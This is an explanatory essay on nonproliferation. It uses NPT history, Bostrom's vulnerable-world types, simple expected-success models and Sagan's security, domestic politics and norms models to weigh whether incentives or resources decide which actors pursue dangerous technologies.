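# Who attempts dangerous technology projects: incentives, resources and nonproliferation

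## The two claims and the terms they use

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep dangerous weapons, especially nuclear ones, from spreading to actors that do not have them. North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons without being rich, while most wealthy industrial states have none, though many could have built them. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that only nine states have the bomb because nearly all the others weighed its advantages and drawbacks and decided against it.

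Few experts expected this. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had so far resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight likely candidates for the next ten years. Four of the eight (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) have never built a weapon. Healey's remark implies that ability leads to weapons. If that were right, the next nuclear states should have been the ones with the most reactors, engineers and money, but for the most part they were not.

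### The two claims

Two general claims about dangerous capabilities draw on this history. The first is that keeping a capability out of reach matters most when many actors would want it. The second is that who tries to get it depends more on incentives than on resources.

Either claim could be true with the other false, although both can sound like "motives are what count". Suppose a hundred states could all build some weapon if nobody stood in the way, and an export control defeats half of all attempts. The control prevents thirty arsenals if sixty of the states would try, but only one if two would try. The first claim is about that difference, which depends on how many states would try and not on which ones. The second claim is about which ones. If the sixty are simply the sixty richest, the second claim is false, but the control still prevents thirty arsenals. If only two states would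 try, both poor and badly frightened of a neighbour, the second claim looks right, but the control does very little.

The first claim concerns how many actors want a technology, and the second concerns which ones pursue it. If the second claim is true, a list of the states with money and industry is a poor guide to how many would try, and anyone deciding where export controls will do the most good also has to consider threats and alliances. But the second claim doesn't show that denial is useless, because access to equipment could still determine who succeeds even if motives determine who tries.

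The second claim is also vague, because "more than" can mean two things. It can mean that incentives predict attempts better than resources do across some set of actors, or that a change in incentives would alter more decisions than a change in resources of similar size. A variable can predict attempts well even if changing it would alter few decisions, and the reverse is also possible. The comparison also depends on which actors are included. Nearly all industrial states could afford a small arsenal, so differences in wealth explain little about which of them attempt one. If private individuals are included, resources explain a great deal, since all but a very few of them could never pay for a nuclear programme.

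### Actors, motives and means

An *actor* can be a state, an armed group or a single person. An *attempt* is a sustained, organised effort to acquire a capability, so a minister who only talks about building a bomb has not made one. The effort does not have to succeed, so a government that runs a secret programme for ten years and then abandons it has still made an attempt.

An attempt requires some willingness and some opportunity. *Willingness* is how strongly an actor wants to seek a capability, after considering all the costs and benefits. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan, expressed extreme willingness when he said his people would eat "grass or leaves" to get the bomb. *Opportunity* means having the technology, materials, money and organisation that an attempt needs.

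Willingness depends heavily on an actor's *incentive structure*, meaning the gains and penalties its situation creates for trying. A hostile neighbour increases the gains, an ally's protection reduces them, and the prospect of sanctions adds a penalty. Prestige and domestic politics can also matter. In *Nuclear Logics*, Etel Solingen compared nine cases in East Asia and the Middle East and attributed much of the difference between them to conditions inside the states. She argues that leaders who favour integration into the world economy tend to renounce nuclear weapons, while those who reject it tend to pursue them. This explanation is also based on incentives, though not mainly military ones.

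*Resources* are the money, industry, skilled people and materials that an actor can use in an attempt. They contribute to opportunity but do not guarantee it. A rich state has less opportunity than its budget would suggest if suppliers refuse to sell to it, and a poor state has more if a foreign supplier is generous.

*Suppression* is any measure that keeps a capability out of actors' reach, whether by secrecy, export controls, bans or force.

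An actor's willingness to attempt a programme depends partly on its resources, because a cost that a large economy could easily afford could ruin a small one. If "incentives" covers everything that affects willingness, then incentives explain every attempt, since no actor tries without being willing to. The second claim is then true by definition. To be worth testing, it has to treat the incentive structure (threats, allies, sanctions, prestige) as separate from resources (money, industry, people, materials) and compare how much each explains.

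### Wanting, trying, succeeding, using

Writers on proliferation often fail to distinguish between wanting a capability, trying to get it, succeeding, and using it. Robichaud counts about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. This count combines considering, which is a form of wanting, with pursuing, which is a form of trying. That is sensible for a history of the period but too coarse for the second claim, which is about what leads an actor from wanting to trying.

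Trying to get nuclear weapons is different from succeeding. Iraq, Syria and Libya all ran illicit programmes but never got a weapon, so a list of current nuclear-armed states leaves them out. It also leaves out South Africa, which built six warheads and then dismantled them. A state can also come to possess weapons without trying. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance. A study of which states have weapons therefore mixes the causes of trying with the causes of success, and resources may matter far more for success than for trying.

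Using a weapon is a further step. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many governments want nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and hope never to use them. States with something to lose have followed this pattern, but a person or group whose aim is mass killing might not.

### Fissile material and nuclear latency

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains such a reaction, and enrichment is the industrial process that raises that share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel is used up, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Making either material is the main hurdle for a state that wants a bomb,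 and Robichaud calls the two materials the limiting factor. Knowledge has not been much of a barrier for a long time because, he writes, the basic understanding of how to build the weapon quickly escaped official secrecy.

Enrichment plants also make fuel for power reactors, and reprocessing plants recover material that those reactors can reuse. A state can therefore build most of what a weapons programme would need while generating electricity and without breaking any promise. Doing so gives it *nuclear latency*, the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly soon without having built any. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen states keep some latency as a hedge.

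That number weakens his own argument somewhat. Of the more than 190 states, well over a hundred have neither the bomb nor any quick way to get it. Some of these no doubt weighed the costs and decided against it, but others never had a real choice, and limited resources explain their abstention as well as incentives do. The useful comparison is between the nine states that have the bomb and the two dozen or so that could build it fairly soon but have not.

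Latency also makes it hard to tell when an attempt has begun. A government that builds an enrichment plant has increased its opportunity to build nuclear weapons, but whether it has begun an attempt depends on its intentions, which outsiders have to guess. Researchers who compile lists of nuclear programmes can therefore reasonably disagree about when hedging becomes an attempt.

### The treaty and the nine

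The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its members agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. The full text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a nuclear device since then.

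The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *understanding the text of the treaty* explains that this is because the technology for a supposedly peaceful explosive would be indistinguishable from that for a weapon, and such a device could easily become one. India, which never joined the treaty, described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion.

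Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. It also bars all members from supplying fissile material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. Article IV, by contrast, affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how for that purpose. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

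The checks have limits. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its own material and facilities, and inspectors work from that declaration. In the 1990s it emerged that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The IAEA responded with stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, but these bind only the states that accept them, about 140 by Robichaud's count. He thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably still succeed. Article X also lets any member leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

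*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable ones, while SIPRI estimates that North Korea has around 60. The size of an arsenal hardly matters for the second claim, because a state that builds only sixty warheads has still tried to get nuclear weapons.

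A newer and stricter agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, bans the weapons for everyone. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries have joined or are joining it. All nine nuclear-armed states stay out, and so do the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. These allies include many of the rich abstainers in the opening contrast. Their restraint does not show a lack of interest in nuclear deterrence, because they already get it from the United States.

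### Supply-side and demand-side measures

Governments can counter proliferation by reducing supply or demand. A *supply-side measure*, also called denial, makes a capability harder to obtain. A standard example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states began to form in 1974 and whose members follow common guidelines on sensitive nuclear sales. Israel used force for the same purpose when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A *demand-side measure* makes actors want a capability less. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, which reduced how much safer a bomb could make them. The threat of sanctions also reduces demand by adding a penalty for seeking the capability.

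A measure counts as one or the other according to how it works, and many work both ways. Sanctions in force drain the money and imports that a programme needs. The prospect of sanctions may also deter a government from starting a programme, and Robichaud thinks they have done more good this way, since their record against states already set on a bomb is mixed. Safeguards make cheating slower and riskier, and they also reassure a state that its neighbours are not cheating, which removes one reason to start a programme of its own.

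A measure can also move opportunity and willingness in opposite directions. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for a study of withdrawal from the NPT and for what it termed the necessary deterrence. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) links the wider argument inside Iran to the American aim of stopping any Iranian nuclear programme. Iran remains a member of the treaty, and its official position is that it does not seek nuclear weapons. A public demand from one state body is weak evidence of what a government will do and falls well short of an attempt, but it suggests that force meant to reduce a state's opportunity can increase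 its willingness.

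## When denying a capability matters: the number of actors who would want it

Fissile material is so hard to make that most people who might like to have a bomb have never had to be stopped by export controls or air strikes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The widely cited paper sorts dangerous technologies partly by how many of the actors who could use them would want to.

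### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a history in which Szilard goes on to discover that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, make a nuclear bomb. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but he would have to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and someone else would soon discover the method anyway. If the American government then banned nuclear physics, students and dismissed professors would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. As a last resort, the government could try to confiscate the ingredients, but they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

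It was not obvious in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make, as the physicist Michael Nielsen shows by comparing prices in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000 wholesale, while the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. Since the energy itself is cheap, the difficulty comes from particular facts about uranium and plutonium, which physicists had to discover.

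Bostrom generalises the story into a hypothesis that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

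The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No mechanism reliably gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

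### Many able and few willing, or few able and many willing

A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would want to cause mass destruction, is enough to make devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that anyone could make. Hardly anyone would want to blow up a city, but if everyone could, some people would. Bostrom finds it plausible that this residual, which no punishment could deter, includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

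In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, a few powerful actors, usually states, have the means to cause devastation and ordinary reasons to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side strikes first survives more or less unscathed. A government that doesn't want war might still start one out of fear that its rival is about to. In reality, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, especially on submarines, that could survive an attack and hit back, so neither could make itself safe by attacking first.

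A *Type-2b vulnerability* involves a great many actors, each of whom gains a little from an act that does a little damage. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. He also imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income would tempt half the world. (His remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents that nobody intends, so the number of actors with bad motives does not matter there.)

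If nuclear weapons were easy to make, so many people could use them that they would be dangerous even though almost nobody would want to. A first strike that was safe for the attacker would be dangerous even if only two governments could launch one, because both would have a strong reason to do so. Bostrom writes that a handful of actors with this ability would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to strike.

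### Ease and harm

The more harm a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two scenarios that take the same effort but differ in harm. In a world of "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotonnes. A well-funded terrorist group would be far more dangerous than it is now, but most cities would probably survive, because each further attack takes another device. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years, since groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have sought such weapons.

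The two worlds could have the same number of willing teams, but civilisation can withstand a great many successes with small nuclear devices and none with the pathogen. The number of actors who want a weapon therefore does not by itself determine how much suppression is worth.

### A model of access, willingness and success

A simple model makes this more exact. It is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from Bostrom. Suppose that N actors have access to a capability, that a share w of them would attempt to acquire it, and that each attempt succeeds with chance s. The expected number of successes, L, is

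L = N × w × s

If the actors decide independently and each one's chance of trying and succeeding (w × s) is small, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ws)^N. This is close to exp(−L), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −L, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − exp(−L).

Denying one actor access to a capability prevents, on average, a number of successes equal to the probability that the actor would try multiplied by the probability that an attempt would succeed. In this sense, denial matters most where many actors would want the capability. Suppose one attempt in five succeeds and a supplier refuses to sell to ten states. The refusal prevents one success on average if half of such states would have tried, but only 0.02 if one in a hundred would have.

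The claim holds for blanket measures, which apply to actors regardless of their intentions. If intelligence services know which states are trying to get the capability, denying it to one of them prevents s successes, however few such states there are. Good information about intentions can therefore make denial worthwhile even when few actors want the capability.

L depends on all three factors in the same way. A ban that cuts off half the actors halves N. An export control that defeats half of all attempts halves s, and a security guarantee that satisfies half of the would-be builders halves w. Each of them halves L, with the following results:

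| Expected successes (L) | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving access | Fall in that chance | Successes prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points | 0.05 |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 24 points | 0.5 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1 point | 5 |

If harms add up, so that ten successes are about ten times as bad as one, the last column matters, and suppression is worth more when demand is higher. If a single success is ruinous, the fall in the chance of at least one success matters instead, and partial suppression helps most at moderate demand. Halving access reduces that chance most when L is about 1.4, from 75 to 50 per cent. The chance is small to begin with when demand is low, and when demand is high, somebody will almost certainly succeed even after access is halved.

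The export control imagined earlier, which defeats half of all attempts, can be more useful against many attempts or against few, depending on the goal. It prevents far more arsenals when there are sixty attempts than when there are two. But if the goal is to keep every state from getting the weapon, the control is practically useless against sixty attempts and has a one-in-four chance of succeeding against two.

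For nuclear weapons, the number of arsenals seems the more accurate measure, because nine states have them and none of those acquisitions has so far been ruinous. For something like bio-doom, partial suppression quickly becomes inadequate as the number of expected successes grows. If ten successes are expected, access must be cut by 93 per cent to give an even chance of none. If 8,000 people would try and every attempt would work, the cut must exceed 99.99 per cent. That is why Bostrom thinks the ordinary tools (secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment) cannot be a general answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities.

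Nobody knows L for a weapon that does not yet exist. Bostrom faces the same difficulty in estimating the effect of halving the apocalyptic residual, which he suggests might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the weapon, it might take one person to devastate civilisation, or ten, or many thousands, and he sees little reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the old size of the residual and the new one. A factor of two is about three-tenths of an order of magnitude, so halving makes a difference in about a tenth of cases if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and in about a twentieth if it spans six.

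The model gives a similar figure for halving access. If L is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between a thousandth and a thousand, halving access lowers the chance of at least one success by about 5 percentage points on average.

### Buying time

Suppression can also be valuable because it causes delay. If successes come at a steady average rate of r a year, the expected wait for the first one is 1/r years. Halving access halves the rate and doubles the expected wait, whatever the level of demand, but the time gained depends on the original rate. At one success a century, halving access adds a hundred years to the expected wait, and at ten a year it adds about five weeks. Measured by years gained, suppression is most effective where few actors want the capability, which is the opposite of the original claim.

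The physician John Sotos published a similar model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He counts the entities that could end a civilisation, E, and gives each the same yearly chance, P, of doing so, whether from malice, folly or accident. The civilisation's median survival time is then about 0.7/(E × P) years, so halving E doubles it. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Median survival then reaches a thousand years only if each leader's yearly chance of ending civilisation is no more than 0.035 per cent.

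For biotechnology, E could be far larger. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, and calculates a median survival time of 3.8 years. If the work cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and the median would rise to 251 years. At $10 billion, 228 could pay, and the same formula gives about 3,000 years.

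The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and the results scale directly with it, so the estimates in years mean little. Sotos also concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms today. The comparison still shows how much protection a high price can give, even if it changes no one's motives.

In these calculations access stays constant, but when a technology is spreading, a single cut in access adds less delay. Sotos gives a formula for an E that grows by a fixed percentage each year. With growth of 2 per cent, a median wait of 100 years shrinks to about 55. Halving the initial access then lengthens the wait to about 80 years, rather than doubling it to 110.

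A short delay can still be valuable if somebody is working on a defence. Bostrom notes that even a month could matter when a technology carries a significant risk every month until the defence is ready. Suppose a vaccine will take ten years and successes come at a rate of one a decade. The expected number of successes before the vaccine arrives, L, is then 1, and halving access cuts the chance of disaster in that period from 63 to 39 per cent. The best opportunity may come early, because a new technique often needs special equipment and training at first, so for a few years only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Bostrom thinks that screening those staff more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk during that time.

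### Whether small actors are becoming more dangerous

All this matters for individuals and small groups only if they can obtain something capable of great harm. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that this is becoming easier. In a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology warn that guns, germs, computer hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but says he has yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend.

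Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by an index of lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal. Sandberg added that the heavier weapons need large support teams and that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

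Hanson's evidence suggests that s in the model has stayed close to zero for individuals who want to kill on a huge scale, which keeps L low however many of them there are. That is a good reason not to assume that Type-1 danger is already rising. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a sudden break in the trend, such as Hiroshima, which could not have been predicted from a chart of weapons up to 1944.

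Hanson also worries that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. We can also imagine extreme disasters caused by too much government, and these are very hard to weigh against disasters caused by too little. Bostrom admits he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the surveillance and world government he discusses.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way. It covers all possible future technologies, and even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not show that such an end had been nearly inevitable. He names a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which capabilities that make the end of civilisation almost inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts accept this view as obvious without arguing for it.

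He also points out that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is easier to deal with where there are firefighters and fire-retardant materials, and whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. A defence that stops half of all attacks lowers the expected number of disasters as much as halving access would, without anyone having to identify the attackers.

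### What actors want the capability for

A count of the actors who want a capability leaves out how likely each is to use it and how much damage each could do. A state that builds nuclear weapons purely as a deterrent can succeed without causing a catastrophe. If twenty new nuclear states each had a 1 per cent chance of ever using a weapon, the expected number that did so would be 0.2, compared with 1 for a single group that was certain to use its weapon. However, a state with a large arsenal could do far more damage if it did attack.

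Deterrence can also fail, and experts disagree about how much luck was involved during the Cold War. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also reports that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of war was always very low. A state that builds weapons purely for deterrence may also later have a reason to attack, if a change in technology makes a first strike safe.

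Rare motives can matter more than common ones when the harm is extreme. The expected harm avoided by denying a capability to one actor is w × s multiplied by the harm of a success. Suppose a tenth of actors would seek a weapon that kills a thousand people, and one in a million would seek a weapon that kills a billion. If attempts are equally likely to succeed, denying an actor the second weapon prevents ten times as many expected deaths as denying the first. Sotos describes the limiting case, in which a single capable entity is certain to act and the median survival time falls to zero, regardless of everyone else's restraint.

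### The price of suppression

When many actors want a capability, suppressing it is harder as well as more valuable. Each of them may buy from smugglers, and each government among them may refuse to join an agreement to ban it. The preventive policing Bostrom describes is meant for acts that nearly everyone condemns, so a ban on something that half the world's governments want could not count on the same support.

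Secrets are also harder to keep when many people hold them. Bostrom observes that if many actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the probability that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each holder of a secret independently has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten holders and over 99 per cent with five hundred.

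When many actors want a capability and a single success would be ruinous, only near-total suppression does much good, and that is drastic. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officials can send a police unit. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The loss of liberty is the greater obstacle, as Bostrom acknowledges. Nielsen is not at all sure that any benefit would justify it, though he thinks it worth asking whether someone could design a surveillance system that protects freedom.

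### When willingness changes

The model treats willingness as fixed, but one actor's success can give its rivals a reason to try. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the American one. Suppose each success leads on average to m further successes, where m is less than 1. The expected total then rises from L to L/(1 − m), so if m is one half, preventing one early success prevents two in all on average. Denial could then be very valuable even when few actors want the capability, because it prevents the demand that the first success would create. Individuals may also copy one another. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy nuke, people everywhere would think of making another.

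Warnings about a dangerous technology can also attract people to it. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to design, and that a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen thinks early warnings about artificial intelligence also seem to have inspired several people with a taste for power to found what became the leading AI companies. If he is right, an official campaign to suppress a technology may make people want it who had not thought of it before.

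Suppression may also create new enemies, so the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance radicalises more people, which makes the world more vulnerable.

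In the model, a measure that halves access but more than doubles the share of actors who would try leaves the world worse off. It is unknown whether real surveillance comes near that point. Ćirković relies on a novel and scholarship about totalitarianism, and offers no data on how people become mass killers.

He proposes limiting totalitarianism and deradicalising some of the people it has already affected, which he says would buy time even if the residual never shrank to zero. Bostrom expects less from this, since some weapons would need only one willing person. He is more hopeful about changing motives when the dangerous actors are a few states. He writes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the governments able to launch one felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do.

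## Incentives: what makes an actor try

The model of access, willingness and success treats w, the share of actors who would try, as a given number. In practice that share depends on what each actor expects to gain and lose. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, an actor attempts to acquire a capability if

pV − C − qS > 0

Here p is the actor's own estimate of the chance of success, V is the value of the capability to that actor, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that others catch the actor, and S is the penalty they would then impose. V, C and S are in the same arbitrary units. The variable w is the share of actors for whom the total is above zero.

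### Two invented states

A nuclear weapon would be worth a great deal to a poor state with a hostile neighbour and no ally. It would add little to the safety of a rich state that depends on exports and has a nuclear-armed ally, and sanctions would hurt that state badly.

| | Poor, threatened state | Rich, protected state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weapon (V) | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
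| Cost (C) | 20 | 5 |
| Expected penalty (qS) | 10 | 40 |
| pV − C − qS | +20 | −36 |

The rich state could build the weapon more easily, but only the poor one tries. Even if the project were free and certain to succeed, the rich state's total would rise only to −30, because the expected penalty would still exceed the weapon's value, V. The rich state would try if its ally abandoned it and V rose above 50, or if the expected penalty fell below 4.

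Resources do matter for the poor state. It stops if the cost rises above 40 or if p falls below 0.3, which could happen if foreign suppliers refuse to sell it equipment. It also stops if an ally's promise of protection brings V below 60.

Resources affect the rule through p and C. If the expected penalty exceeds V, no amount of money or engineering makes an attempt worthwhile. Resources can therefore change the decision only for actors who value the capability more than they fear the penalty.

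Even among those actors, a moderate change in resources may not affect whether they try. In *Nuclear Politics*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that even a few nuclear weapons improve a state's chances of survival so much that demand for them hardly responds to price. Restricting supply may then only make the programme more expensive. The poor state above would still go ahead if its costs almost doubled.

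### The answer depends on the group compared

Suppose ten states have the poor state's V, C and expected penalty, but their chance of success, p, ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The seven with p above 0.3 try, so resources alone explain which states try. Now suppose ten other states have the rich state's p, C and expected penalty, but V ranges from 5 to 95 in steps of 10. The five with V above 50 try, and the whole difference is due to incentives. All twenty states follow the same rule, so whether incentives or resources "determine" who tries depends on which varies more within the group.

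Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. According to Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, only about a fifth of the states that could have built them by 2006 had done so. Since all these states had the means, a lack of means cannot explain why most of them abstained. It could explain why most private individuals do, so a claim that incentives matter more than resources should name the group it covers.

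Wealth can also change V and S. A rich state can buy enough conventional weapons to feel safe without a bomb, and if it trades a lot, it has more to lose from sanctions. Bhutto, who had spoken of eating grass to get the bomb, said as prime minister in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. Greater wealth can so make an attempt both easier and less attractive. If a study finds no link between wealth and attempts, the reason may be that these two effects cancel out.

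### Threats, domestic politics and prestige

The rule is useless if we infer V from the decision we are trying to explain. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found that scholars often did this: they observed a decision to build nuclear weapons and worked backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. For a theory to be useful, we need to specify in advance what makes V high or S low. Sagan compares three possible explanations, which he calls models.

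In his *security model*, V comes from foreign military threats, especially nuclear ones. A state with a nuclear rival builds its own weapons if it is strong enough, and otherwise relies on a nuclear ally. Each new nuclear state gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A state gives up its programme when the threat recedes.

This model tends to predict too many nuclear states. Hymans points out that if today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy, and a bomb takes years to build, a cautious state should not rely on anyone's guarantee. Every state that can build the bomb should then do so. In this extreme version, a theory about motives implies that resources alone decide who tries, because every state is equally motivated. Four-fifths of capable states abstained, which is strong evidence against the extreme version.

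A milder version, in which only badly threatened states without a reliable ally try, fits better but still explains some cases poorly. India did not test a device until 1974, ten years after China's first test. Several European states felt threatened by the Soviet Union in the 1950s and had reason to doubt American protection, but among those without the bomb, only France built one.

In the *domestic politics model*, states pursue nuclear weapons because doing so benefits people inside the state. Nuclear scientists may want interesting work and bigger budgets, military officers may want a new role, and politicians may want votes. Sagan describes how such people can form a coalition, exaggerate foreign threats and lobby for a programme that does little for national security. If he is right, programmes can start without a serious threat and end when a new government takes power. He thinks India's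 1974 test fits this model best. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on it with a small circle of advisers and scientists and told her defence minister only ten days beforehand. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. He admits that this doesn't prove her motive, which she never explained.

Sagan also concedes that nobody has a well-developed theory of when these coalitions form and win. The gap is serious because almost every state with a nuclear industry has scientists who would welcome more money, so their ambitions alone cannot explain why so few states try.

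In the *norms model*, nuclear weapons are symbols. Sagan compares them to national airlines, which some small, poor countries run because their leaders think modern states must have them. He argues that Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb mainly as proof that France was still an independent great power.

The same weapon can bring prestige at one time, which adds to V, and disgrace later, which reduces it. By the 1990s most states had joined the NPT, and the best-known seekers of the bomb were states such as Iraq and North Korea. Sagan argues that when Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil, the treaty made Western economic threats more credible and made American payments look like help in keeping an international promise.

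Debs and Monteiro object that six of today's nine nuclear states built the bomb before the NPT took effect, so a norm against proliferation cannot explain why those six built it and others did not. They add that the superpowers promoted the treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. If so, the norm was partly a product of security interests. Their first objection is weaker against Sagan, who thinks that norms favoured the bomb then. But many governments wanted prestige in those years, so that desire doesn't explain why so few of them sought the bomb.

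Sagan accepts that security best explains the largest number of cases, but he disagrees that it explains them all. He thinks different states have built or renounced nuclear weapons for different reasons.

### Whose gain and whose penalty

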